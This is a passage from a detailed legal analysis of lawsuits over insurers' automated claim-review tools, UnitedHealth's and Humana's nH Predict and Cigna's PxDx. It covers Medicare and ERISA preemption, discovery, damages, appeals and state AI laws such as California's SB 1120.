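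It was less obvious that "State law" includes common-law duties, such as the duty to keep a contract. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let injury suits proceed under a federal boating statute that displaced state "law or regulation", partly because Congress would not have needed to add "regulation" if "law" already covered everything. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota acknowledged that the Medicare clause uses the same two words. But the Medicare clause displaces "any" law where the boating statute had "a" law, and it lacks the boating statute's saving clause for common-law claims. CMS has also stated that the amended clause reaches common law to the extent that it would "specifically regulate" a plan. The difference between "a" and "any" is a weak reason to take away a patient's right to sue. The missing saving clause seems the best of these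 reasons, because the Supreme Court relied heavily on the boating statute's saving clause in *Sprietsma*.

The Minnesota court followed *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Wehbi* (2021) in deciding how far the clause extends. In that case, the Eighth Circuit considered North Dakota's rules for companies that manage drug benefits. Under *Wehbi*, a state law is preempted if it regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates the purpose of one. But states have some room to fill in details where the federal rule is very general and they usually control the subject. For example, one federal rule in the case required only that drug plans offer pharmacies a contract with "reasonable and relevant terms and conditions".

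### The seven claims against UnitedHealth

The patients' contract claim relies on the Evidence of Coverage, a document that explains what the plan covers and how it works. UnitedHealth's version stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and did not mention AI. Judge John Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide whether the company kept this promise just by reading the document and finding out who made the decisions. It would not have to apply a Medicare standard, so he let the claim proceed.

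The second claim, for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, survived for the same reason. Courts read this covenant into contracts to stop one side from depriving the other of the benefits of the deal. A company that has a physician sign whatever the program recommends might satisfy the literal words of its promise and still breach the covenant.

The third claim, unjust enrichment, allows a plaintiff to recover money that the defendant cannot fairly keep. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth had taken their money while intending to deny "medical payments owed" to them. The court held this claim preempted because it would have had to decide which payments the company owed, and Medicare regulations already determine what a plan must cover.

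The fourth claim was for insurance bad faith. Some states let a policyholder recover more than the unpaid benefit if an insurer unreasonably refuses to pay it, so this claim might have paid for Keller's second hip. A jury could not find UnitedHealth liable without deciding whether the denial was reasonable and whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict to make it. Federal regulations govern both subjects, so this claim was preempted too, although it had at first seemed to the judge to concern only the company's motives.

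The last three claims relied on state statutes. The patients sued for negligence per se based on Oregon's rules for settling insurance claims. They also sued under Minnesota's equivalent rules and under California's unfair competition law and insurance code. All three states essentially require insurers to evaluate each claim promptly, individually and by reasonable standards. Medicare regulations cover the same subjects, including deadlines for decisions and notices to patients, and the court held all three claims preempted.

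The patients could have saved these three claims only by showing that they fell within the area *Wehbi* leaves to the states. The judge concluded that they had not done so, because they had not shown that states usually control coverage decisions. The judge also reasoned that the state laws would have added only a duty to be "reasonable", which is no more specific than the federal rule, which already requires insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

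The court did not address a weakness in that last reason. CMS added those details to the regulation in 2023, and they applied to coverage from January 2024. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and the patients filed their first complaint in November 2023. The regulations in force when the patients lost their coverage may have been general enough for the states to supplement, although federal rules already required a health professional to review denials. The court dismissed the five claims with prejudice, so the patients cannot simply refile them, and an appeal is their main chance to raise this point.

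In both the contract and bad faith claims, the patients object that a program did the work of physicians, but the two claims rest on different duties. UnitedHealth chose to promise that clinicians would make the decisions, while the law of bad faith applies to every insurer in the state, whatever it promised. Distinguishing the claims on this basis is sensible, but it makes a patient's rights depend on a written promise that few people read before choosing a plan.

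### Why more claims survived against Humana

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky called the Minnesota ruling the most persuasive authority and still reached different results on some claims:

| Claim | UnitedHealth | Humana |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Proceeds |
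| Fraud | Not brought | Proceeds |
| Insurance bad faith | Preempted | Patients conceded preemption |
| State insurance and competition statutes | Three preempted | One preempted, two conceded |

Humana first denied that its Evidence of Coverage was a contract. The judge pointed out that the document describes its contents as "part of our contract with you". She then treated the contract and implied covenant claims as the Minnesota court had.

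She let the unjust enrichment claim proceed because the patients based it, like their contract claim, on premiums paid for a review they never received. A court can decide whether members received that review without deciding which treatments Medicare covers. One sentence of the opinion lists this claim as preempted, but the reasoning and the final order let it go forward. The Minnesota patients had also complained of paying too much for their insurance, but their claim failed, perhaps partly because that judge focused on the passage about medical payments.

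The fraud claim, which alleges that Humana concealed its use of an algorithm from people choosing a plan, looks less secure than the others. Humana argued that silence is fraud only if the company had a duty to speak, and that any such duty here comes from the Medicare statute. The court did not answer this argument directly. It relied on *Hofler v. Aetna* (2002), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Medicare "does not completely preempt state tort law claims". *Hofler* predates the 2003 amendment. It also concerned "complete preemption", which determines whether a state claim becomes a federal one for jurisdiction, not whether federal law defeats the claim.

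### The Ninth Circuit's stricter rule

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Oregon and seven other western states, has a stricter rule. In *Uhm v. Humana* (2010), a couple alleged that Humana took their premiums for a drug plan and failed to provide the drugs. The court held that the same preemption clause, which also applies to Medicare drug plans, defeated their fraud and consumer protection claims. It treated their contract claim as a claim for benefits, which they should have taken through the Medicare appeals process, so it did not decide whether federal law preempted that claim.

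*Aylward v. SelectHealth* (2022) went further, holding that when a Part C standard sets out a plan's duty, it displaces any state duty on the same subject, even one that matches, enforces or supplements it. The rule covers laws that apply to everyone as well as laws aimed at insurers. The Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2026) in *Estate of Ahmad v. UnitedHealth* applied it to allegedly deceptive marketing of a Medicare Advantage plan. CMS regulates such marketing extensively, so the clause preempted the claims. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it did not involve AI or a denial of care.

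The estate in *Ahmad* sued UnitedHealth's parent company and one of its subsidiaries, arguing that the preemption clause did not protect them because neither was itself a Medicare Advantage organisation. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the claims depended entirely on the companies' work for such an organisation. A contractor like naviHealth could use the same reasoning to claim protection.

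The estate also asked the court to reconsider *Uhm* in light of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The panel saw no reason to, because *Uhm* had not depended on deference to CMS. The Minnesota court did cite the agency's view as one reason for applying the clause to common law, but it also had other reasons, so *Loper Bright* would probably not change its conclusion.

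If Keller brought the nH Predict contract claim in California, her insurer would have a strong argument that Medicare's preemption clause bars it. A federal regulation, 42 C.F.R. 422.566, requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review a denial on medical grounds, and a promise that clinicians will decide concerns the same subject. Under *Aylward*, she could not avoid preemption by arguing that the promise is consistent with the regulation or that contract law applies to every business. A federal court in Montana, also in the Ninth Circuit, held in *Alston v. United Healthcare Services* (2018) that the clause preempted a contract claim over a late coverage decision.

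Keller could answer that the clause displaces only "State law", whereas her insurer wrote this promise itself. The Supreme Court has accepted a similar argument in suits against airlines. The insurer would reply that a promise is enforceable only because of state contract law. The test in *Aylward* is whether the federal and state duties share a subject, which favours the insurer, while the Minnesota court gave weight to the duty's source. I would not expect the contract claims to survive in the Ninth Circuit unless its judges make an exception for voluntary promises. The two pending cases are in other circuits, but an appeal in either could require an appellate court to address the disagreement.

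### Whether an insurer could rewrite the promise

If the surviving claims depend on a sentence in the Evidence of Coverage, an insurer might end them by changing it. CMS prescribes much of the document's wording, but the statement about UnitedHealthcare's clinical staff and physicians seems to be the company's own. UnitedHealth could delete that statement, or add that software may recommend when care should end.

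Deleting the sentence would remove the most direct basis for a contract claim by future members. The implied covenant would probably not replace that basis, since it protects the bargain the parties made and does not usually create a new one. Disclosure would also weaken a fraud claim like the one against Humana, because a company that tells its customers about an algorithm has not concealed it. Members who bought their plans under the old wording would keep their claims.

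A partial disclosure would protect the insurer less. Suppose the insurer tells Keller in the new document that software assists with forecasts but a physician makes every final decision. If the physician approved the forecast without reading Keller's chart, Keller could still argue that the insurer broke its promise. To be safe from contract claims, an insurer would have to promise almost nothing about who decides, which might put off customers and attract questions from CMS. The federal duty to have a health professional review denials would remain, but Keller could not sue for damages under that regulation.

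### The federal rules that apply instead

As written, the regulations that displaced the state claims prohibit much of what the patients allege. Under 42 C.F.R. 422.101, insurers must judge each patient individually, a duty CMS stressed in its February 2024 letter on AI. Since January 2024, insurers may use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish those criteria. Section 422.566 requires a health professional to review a case before the insurer denies coverage.

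According to the letter, a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. The insurer has to reassess the patient's condition and find that she no longer meets Medicare's criteria. If Keller's insurer stopped paying on day 17 only because the program had forecast 16 days, it broke the federal rule as CMS reads it.

In November 2024, CMS proposed an AI regulation that would have required plans to provide equitable access to care whether people or automated systems made the decisions. CMS left the proposal out of its final rule in April 2025 but said it would continue to consider the subject. The omission may have helped the patients' lawsuits, because a published regulation on automated coverage decisions would be a "standard" under the preemption clause. Insurers could then argue that it displaced any state-law duty concerning the use of AI, perhaps including one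 based on a contract. New federal protection could therefore deprive patients of a claim for damages unless Congress or the courts preserved that claim.

The value of the existing rules depends on enforcement. CMS can fine a plan, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract, but a fine would not pay for Keller's operation. The Senate subcommittee found the agency's annual audits ineffective, and neither court's opinion mentions CMS using these powers against an insurer over nH Predict. If the allegations are true and CMS has not acted on them, patients harmed by a forecast face an accountability gap. CMS may have made unpublicised inquiries, and the Minnesota patients are now entitled to UnitedHealth's records of any government investigation into its use of nH Predict.

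### The March 2026 discovery order

UnitedHealth proposed first limiting the exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing facility care to the named patients, and then asking for judgment. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the proposal in September 2025 because the patients were suing on behalf of a proposed class, and the facts about the class and the individuals were too closely connected to separate.

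The patients then asked the court to make UnitedHealth hand over documents in seven categories. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, Judge Elkins granted at least part of the request in every category. UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. It also had to produce records of the savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, the incentives and discipline of the staff who recommended when care should end, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company wanted the search to start in July 2019, when it says it began using the program, but the judge ordered it to produce policy documents from January 2017 so that the patients could compare its practices before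 and after.

She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because these were not relevant to the contract claims. This limit follows from the preemption ruling, which dismissed the claims that would have made the reasonableness of using nH Predict an issue and the program's accuracy important evidence. A contract claim about who made the decisions can succeed even if every forecast was right. The case may therefore reveal much more about how staff used the program than about how often it was wrong.

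From the order, UnitedHealth no longer appears to deny using nH Predict altogether, but it does deny that the program makes coverage decisions, a question Judge Elkins left for later in the case. The company also submitted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. The patients offered no contrary evidence, and the judge excluded records about those facilities. If the statement is true, nH Predict did not directly cause the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials that the Senate subcommittee found for those hospitals.

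UnitedHealth originally had until 30 March to comply. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company obtained another month to produce tens of thousands of documents. The court granted a further extension in May.

### Damages and the filed rate defence

The patients also have to show what the broken promise cost them. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one measure as a "price premium", the extra amount members paid because they expected the promised review. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare premium, so some members may have little to recover.

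UnitedHealth has responded with the filed rate doctrine, under which courts may not award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Insurers submit bids to CMS every year, and their premiums come from those bids. Suppose Keller paid $40 a month for her plan, and a jury found that it was worth only $30 without review by clinicians. UnitedHealth would argue that refunding the other $10 amounts to setting a new premium, which courts may not do.

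The patients argued that the defence came too late, because the deadline for adding one had passed more than a year earlier. They also cited an earlier decision by Judge Tunheim, in a case against another insurer, that the doctrine did not bar claims about a practice the insurer had not disclosed to the regulator. On that reasoning, it matters whether CMS knew, when it reviewed the bids, how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The patients had asked for all bids from 2017 onward, and UnitedHealth largely objected. Judge Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September 2026 without deciding whether it is correct. It now appears in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), alongside preemption, failure to exhaust and compliance with the law.

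The patients have also proposed ordinary compensation for breaches of the Evidence of Coverage. To recover the cost of her missing weeks in the nursing facility, Keller would probably have to show that a clinician who judged her case properly would have kept approving payment. That would reopen the question of what Medicare covers and revive the insurer's preemption and exhaustion arguments. A refund of premiums avoids those arguments but is open to challenge under the filed rate doctrine.

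### The two cases at the end of 2026

Neither case has reached trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. It set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates have probably moved. In September, Judge Elkins gave the patients' experts another month and told both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

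In Kentucky, Humana maintains in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that it "did not use nH Predict to make adverse coverage determinations" and that physicians made each denial individually. The patients agreed to let Humana add a defence, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) does not identify. The order set deadlines of 15 October 2026 for the patients to seek class certification, 13 January 2027 for Humana to respond, and 13 April 2027 for the patients to reply. The court is therefore unlikely to decide before spring 2027 whether the case can proceed as a class action.

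## Cigna's PxDx system and the limited remedies for employer health plans

If Ruth Keller were still working and an employer's health plan covered her nursing care, ERISA would govern her claim instead of the Medicare statute, and she would probably be worse off. A patient who proves that an employer plan wrongly refused to pay can usually recover the payment and little else, even if the refusal led to injury or death. This limit shapes the litigation over PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna uses to review claims in bulk. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed, though Cigna disputes the allegations.

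### ERISA's two barriers

Section 514 of ERISA, 29 U.S.C. 1144, displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. The Supreme Court interprets this as covering laws that have a connection with or reference to such a plan. Read literally, that could cover almost anything, so the Court has set some limits. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), it upheld an Arkansas law on what the companies that manage drug benefits must pay pharmacies. The law could make plans more expensive, but it did not dictate what they covered. A lawsuit over a plan's refusal to pay for treatment is much closer to what Congress meant to displace.

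The second barrier is section 502(a), 29 U.S.C. 1132(a), which lists the lawsuits that plan members can bring. It does not mention state law, but the Supreme Court inferred from the detail of the list that Congress meant it to be complete, so states may not add remedies.

The Court laid the basis for this in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987). Everate Dedeaux hurt his back at work, and over three years his employer's insurer repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability payments. He sued under Mississippi law for the benefits, $250,000 for distress and $500,000 in punitive damages. Section 514 has a saving clause for state laws that regulate insurance, but the Court held that it did not protect Mississippi's bad-faith law, which applied to contracts in general. The Court added that Congress's choice of remedies "would be completely undermined" if plan members could use state law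 to get remedies that Congress had left out of ERISA.

*Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004) involved a Texas law that required health insurers to use ordinary care when deciding what to cover. Juan Davila's plan would not pay for the arthritis drug his doctor had prescribed, and he had a severe reaction to the substitute. Ruby Calad went home soon after a hysterectomy because a Cigna nurse had decided that her plan would not cover a longer stay, and she returned to hospital with complications. Both patients sued under the Texas law, but the justices unanimously held that section 502(a) barred their lawsuits.

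Under *Davila*, federal law bars a state claim if the patient could at some point have sued for the benefit under ERISA and the defendant broke no legal duty independent of ERISA and the plan. Calad could have paid for the extra days and sued for reimbursement, or asked a court to order the coverage. Cigna had to make a coverage decision only because her plan required it, and the Court did not regard the Texas duty of care as independent of the plan. Keller's case against an employer plan would be nearly the same as Calad's. The saving clause would not help her, because the Court said that ERISA overrides even a state law regulating insurance if that law creates a separate way to sue for benefits.

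### A wrongful-death claim over an inhaler

Blaise Cannon had asthma and was covered through his partner's employer. On 18 March 2020 his doctor asked Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts to cover an inhaler, Wixela Inhub. A week later the insurer refused because it had no record that he had tried certain other medicines first, including one within the previous 130 days. He died that year, aged 26 (BenefitsPRO, 2025). His father, Scott Cannon, sued for wrongful death, alleging that the inhaler could have prevented it.

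In *Cannon v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, Inc.*, Judge Lynch (2025) held for the First Circuit that each of ERISA's barriers was enough to defeat Scott Cannon's wrongful-death claim. Section 514 applied because a court would have to consult the plan to decide whether the insurer had wrongly refused the inhaler. Cannon argued that *Rutledge* protected the Massachusetts wrongful-death statute because it mentions neither insurance nor ERISA. But the Arkansas law in *Rutledge* regulated prices, whereas Cannon was using the Massachusetts statute to seek damages for a denied benefit.

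On section 502(a), Blaise's father argued that his claim could never have been an ERISA claim, because he was not a member of the plan and nobody could have sued for wrongful death while Blaise was alive. The court rejected this argument because Massachusetts law treats a wrongful-death claim as an extension of the claim the dead person could have brought. Blaise could have sued for the inhaler but not for damages, so his father could not recover damages either. A few months later, the First Circuit relied on *Cannon* to bar an employee's state-law claims over severance pay.

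Nobody established that the refusal was wrong or that it caused the death. In its *Brief in Opposition to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts stressed that the request form described the asthma as mild and intermittent, and that its letter had explained how to get an expedited appeal. No one appealed. A jury might have found these facts decisive, but because of preemption, no jury would hear them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in its *Order List* (2026) of 12 January.

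The opinion does not mention software, but a program could easily apply the insurer's rule by searching a patient's prescriptions for the last 130 days. The legal result would be the same if a program had applied it, because both barriers depend on what the claimant wants from the court, not on who or what made the decision.

### What a winning patient can recover

Section 502(a)(1)(B) lets a plan member recover benefits due under the plan or obtain a ruling on future ones. The judge may also award lawyers' fees. Section 502(a)(3) allows an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and "other appropriate equitable relief". Equitable relief means the remedies that English and American courts of equity traditionally gave, as opposed to the damages available in courts of law. Neither provision allows punitive damages or compensation for a patient's injury or death.

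Surcharge, the equitable remedy closest to damages, requires a trustee to repay a loss caused by a breach of duty. In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), a dispute about pensions, the Supreme Court suggested that plan members could obtain surcharge. The Court later cast doubt on that passage, and the federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the remedy is still available. A patient's lawyer would ask for it but could not count on getting it.

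Sometimes a plaintiff cannot recover even the value of the denied benefit. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had been waiting for a heart transplant that his plan refused to cover. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that section 502(a)(1)(B) does not allow recovery of the cost of treatment the patient never received. The court left open a narrower equitable claim to money that the defendant had wrongly kept.

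Suppose Keller's facility charges $400 a day and she needed three more weeks there. If she had borrowed the money and stayed, she could sue her employer's plan for $8,400. She went home because she could not afford to stay, so under *Rose* she has no nursing bill to recover, and *Davila* prevents her from claiming for the second hip. The remedy works best for patients who could pay for the care themselves. Others would need a lawyer, and probably a court order, within days of the refusal.

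### How PxDx reviews claims

PxDx is named after the medical shorthand for procedure and diagnosis. A doctor's bill for a test carries one code for the test and another for the patient's condition, and PxDx checks whether the two match under Cigna's criteria. Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a patient complaining of fatigue. If fatigue is not on the list of conditions that justify the test, the system marks the claim for denial, whatever else is in the patient's records.

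The news organisation ProPublica described the system in March 2023, and patients sued Cigna in California that July. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the patients allege that Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files. They also allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

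In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It called PxDx a "claim review process" that helps the company pay for common, cheap tests and treatments and decide whether some of them are medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is ordinarily called an algorithm, so Cigna may be using the name for the whole process, including the doctor's approval. The label matters little to the case, because the patients complain that no doctor judged their claims, which could be true even if the software is very simple.

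The 1.2-second figure is good evidence of who made the decisions, but much weaker evidence of whether they were correct. A doctor can quickly confirm that a plan does not cover a test for a given diagnosis. But a code can leave out the symptom or family history that made the test necessary, and nobody will notice the omission in about a second. Only an audit of denied claims could show how often that happened.

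Cigna has said publicly that PxDx does not deny anyone care because the company uses it after patients have been treated. If so, these patients, unlike Blaise Cannon or Keller, were harmed mainly by an unexpected bill, and an order to pay the benefit would largely repair that harm. Few people would hire a lawyer over the price of one blood test, so the patients sued on behalf of a proposed class.

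### Proving that PxDx made the decision

Six patients brought the California case, which is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung. They claimed unpaid benefits, a breach of fiduciary duty under section 502(a)(3), and a violation of California's unfair competition law. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on each claim in March 2025:

| Patients | Benefits | Fiduciary duty | Unfair competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow | Dismissed | No standing | No standing |
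| Rentsch | Dismissed | Proceeds | Dismissed as too late |
| Dababneh and Abbas | Dismissed | Proceeds | Proceeds |

To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury traceable to the conduct she is challenging. Anyone whose plan refused to pay has standing to sue for the benefit. But the other two legal claims challenged the use of PxDx, so only patients whose insurance claims had gone through PxDx could bring them.

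Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Dr Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, who said that whenever Cigna denies a claim after PxDx review, it sends the patient and the doctor a separate letter listing the billing codes and the coverage policy. Cigna had no such letters for Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow, so Kessel concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims. A defendant can challenge standing with evidence even on a motion to dismiss, and the plaintiffs then have to respond with evidence of their own, which these three did not have.

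The patients had alleged that Cigna "routinely fails to disclose" its use of PxDx. If that is true, a missing letter proves very little. But Cigna holds the records that could confirm the allegation, and the patients had not yet been able to examine them. The judge followed the ordinary rule on disputed standing, and Kessel's statement may well be accurate. Still, the rule lets a company have a plaintiff removed from a case by relying on its own account of a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

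A patient may not be able to tell from the stated reason whether software denied the claim. Cigna told Amanda Bredlow that her procedure code was "missing or invalid", which sounds like something a code-matching program would find, but Cigna says that PxDx did not review her claim. Federal rules require an employer plan to explain a denial and to provide, on request, the documents and internal criteria it relied on, but they do not specifically require it to name any software it used.

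The complaint said that Randall Rentsch had received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed one of his claims. The denial that Cigna identified dated from February 2018. His plan gave him three years to sue over a denial, and California law gave him four. He argued for more time because he had learned about PxDx only from the 2023 article. The judge held that the letter should have alerted him, and dismissed his benefits and unfair competition claims as too late. His fiduciary claim survived because ERISA's three-year limit starts with actual knowledge, and a person can receive a letter without understanding it.

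A PxDx letter can therefore establish a patient's standing but weaken the argument for more time to sue. In its answer, filed a month after the ruling, Cigna denies sending Rentsch a letter about the treatment on the date given in the complaint.

### The claims about plan terms and medical directors

The benefits claim failed for all six patients because a claim under section 502(a)(1)(B) depends on the terms of the plan. Kisting-Leung quoted a Cigna coverage policy that treats the ultrasound she received as medically necessary for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer. The judge pointed out that this policy is a guideline for processing claims and not part of the plan. The other patients disputed Cigna's reasons without identifying any term that entitled them to payment. The judge allowed the patients to correct this drafting fault, but they went ahead with the existing complaint, which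 Cigna answered in May 2025.

The fiduciary claim is the main remaining claim. A fiduciary under ERISA must act in the interests of the plan's members and follow the plan's terms, and Cigna did not dispute that it was one. The patients alleged that their plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that, on the patients' own account, its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

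A written promise about who decides also allowed the nH Predict cases to proceed, by helping state contract claims avoid Medicare preemption. In the Cigna case, the promise supports a federal claim, so preemption is not an issue, but the remedy is weaker. The judge found that the patients could at least seek an injunction changing how Cigna handles claims, but did not decide whether they could also recover money under section 502(a)(3).

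Cigna's answer to the complaint suggests one way it could oppose an injunction. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must normally face a real risk of future harm. According to Cigna, Samantha Dababneh no longer belongs to a plan it administers, while Rentsch belongs to one now but did not when the suit began. If the court finds that neither faces such a risk, the plaintiffs could lose the only remedy the judge has clearly approved.

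The unfair competition claim rests on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that section 514 displaced this claim because it concerned the processing of benefits. Judge Drozd agreed that section 514 would ordinarily do so, but applied the saving clause because the state law is aimed at insurers and changes the policies they can offer. Californians can no longer choose a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a health professional make these decisions.

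Cigna did not argue that section 502(a) also barred the claim, so the judge did not consider it. Cigna would have had a serious argument under *Davila*. The patients could have answered that the duty is independent of the plan, because a court can decide whether a doctor reviewed a claim without deciding whether the plan covered the treatment. Another insurer would probably raise section 502(a), so this part of the ruling is weak support for similar claims elsewhere.

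### Snyder and the schedule for 2027

A second proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, calling the news article behind the suit "misleading", according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) docket page. The two cases now share most of their evidence. The parties in the California case reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that each of its witnesses would testify once for both cases.

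At the time of that filing, in August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs in California. The parties asked Judge Drozd to make the patients' class certification brief due on 29 October, Cigna's response on 11 January 2027 and the patients' reply on 15 March. They did not propose to move the trial from 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors exercised any judgment when they approved PxDx denials.

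### Internal appeals and deference to the plan

ERISA requires plans to offer members a full and fair review of a denial. Courts have added a requirement, not found in the statute, that members use this review before suing. Because judges created this exhaustion rule, they can excuse a member from it more freely than they can under the Medicare statute. They do so if an appeal would be futile or could not provide an adequate remedy, or if the plan blocked access to it. Federal regulations also treat a member as having exhausted the process if the plan seriously breaks the rules for handling claims.

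The appeals process is faster than Medicare's. A plan must usually decide an urgent appeal within 72 hours and an appeal over a bill for past treatment within 60 days. Under the Affordable Care Act, a patient who loses an internal appeal on a medical question can generally take it to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the plan. Blaise Cannon did not use either kind of appeal. His insurer told the Supreme Court that, if his father's claim had not been preempted, it would have asked the trial judge to dismiss the claim for failure to exhaust the appeals process.

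The federal rules on appeals also make futility hard to show in a case about software. When a denial involves medical judgment, the plan must consult a suitable health professional on appeal and may not defer to the first decision. An insurer can therefore argue that a person will correct any mistake the software made. The rules have no equivalent requirement for the first decision, so unless the plan's terms or a state law requires more, an employer plan may be able to let software issue the initial denial and involve a doctor only for the minority of patients who appeal.

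Courts disagree about whether patients must exhaust internal appeals before suing over a breach of ERISA itself rather than for a benefit. The Ninth Circuit generally does not require this, while the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, does. Cigna has pleaded failure to exhaust as a defence in California. Dababneh and Rentsch can respond that an internal appeal might have reversed a particular denial but would not have stopped Cigna from using PxDx.

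If a patient does reach court, the judge may ask only whether the denial was reasonable. Under *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), a judge decides a benefits dispute afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms. Most plans could add a clause granting that discretion, and many did. The judge then overturns a decision only if the administrator abused its discretion, usually based on the documents the administrator had. An insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, which the judge may weigh while still deferring to the insurer.

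Deference makes less sense if a program made the decision. Courts defer to administrators because the plan gave them discretion, and the Ninth Circuit has held that an administrator who never exercised that discretion does not get deference. A patient could argue that approving a batch of denials in seconds is not an exercise of discretion. Judge Drozd did not have to decide this because he rejected Cigna's reading of the promise even under the deferential test.

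### State laws on AI and the self-funded gap

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, requires an insurer's AI or other software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and not rely only on group data. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed professional may make that decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

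These laws avoid preemption under section 514 only through its saving clause for insurance regulation. The reasoning in *Kisting-Leung* should help California defend SB 1120, which added its AI rules to the same section of the Health and Safety Code. State officials can enforce those rules against insurers. SB 1120 is less useful to an injured patient, because California's unfair competition law provides injunctions and restitution but not damages.

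Many employers self-fund their health plans, paying workers' medical claims from their own funds instead of buying insurance. They hire a company such as Cigna to process the claims. Section 514 bars states from "deeming" an employer's plan to be an insurance company in order to regulate it. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court applied this deemer clause to a Pennsylvania law that stopped health plans from taking a share of a member's settlement after a car accident. The state could enforce the law against insurers, but not against a self-funded plan.

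SB 1120 therefore protects a worker in Los Angeles whose employer bought a policy from Cigna, but probably not her neighbour whose employer pays claims itself and hired Cigna to administer them. Both may carry Cigna cards, and the same software may review their bills. Self-funded plans like the neighbour's covered 63% of workers with employer coverage in 2024, according to KFF's survey of employers. The share was 79% at large firms and 20% at small ones.

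A state rule about who may deny a claim would probably fail even if the state relied on *Rutledge* and applied the rule to the administrator instead of the plan. The Arkansas law in *Rutledge* survived because it affected only costs, while a rule about who may deny a claim governs what the Court calls "a central matter of plan administration". Self-funding may also become an issue again in *Kisting-Leung*. Judge Drozd described the patients' plans as insured and did not discuss the deemer clause, but Cigna's answer describes them as plans that it administered for the patients' employers. If one of them turns out to be self-funded, the unfair competition claim under that plan could fail.

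The federal Department of Labor supervises self-funded plans. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers such plans, alleging that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based only on diagnosis codes and had rejected claims for drug tests without checking whether the tests were necessary. UMR later agreed to pay about $20 million. The allegations resemble those about PxDx, and the case shows that the department can obtain money for patients who would never have sued over a single bill. But the department could not have obtained damages for a death like Blaise Cannon's.

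### A misrepresentation claim that survived

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that ERISA does not displace an out-of-network medical provider's state-law claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to Horvitz & Levy's *ERISA does not preempt out-of-network medical provider's negligent misrepresentation claim* (2026), a surgery centre phoned Aetna, which administered a patient's employer health plan, before operating on her. Aetna allegedly said that the plan would pay the usual rate for the operation. It then paid the much lower Medicare rate, about 5% of the bill.

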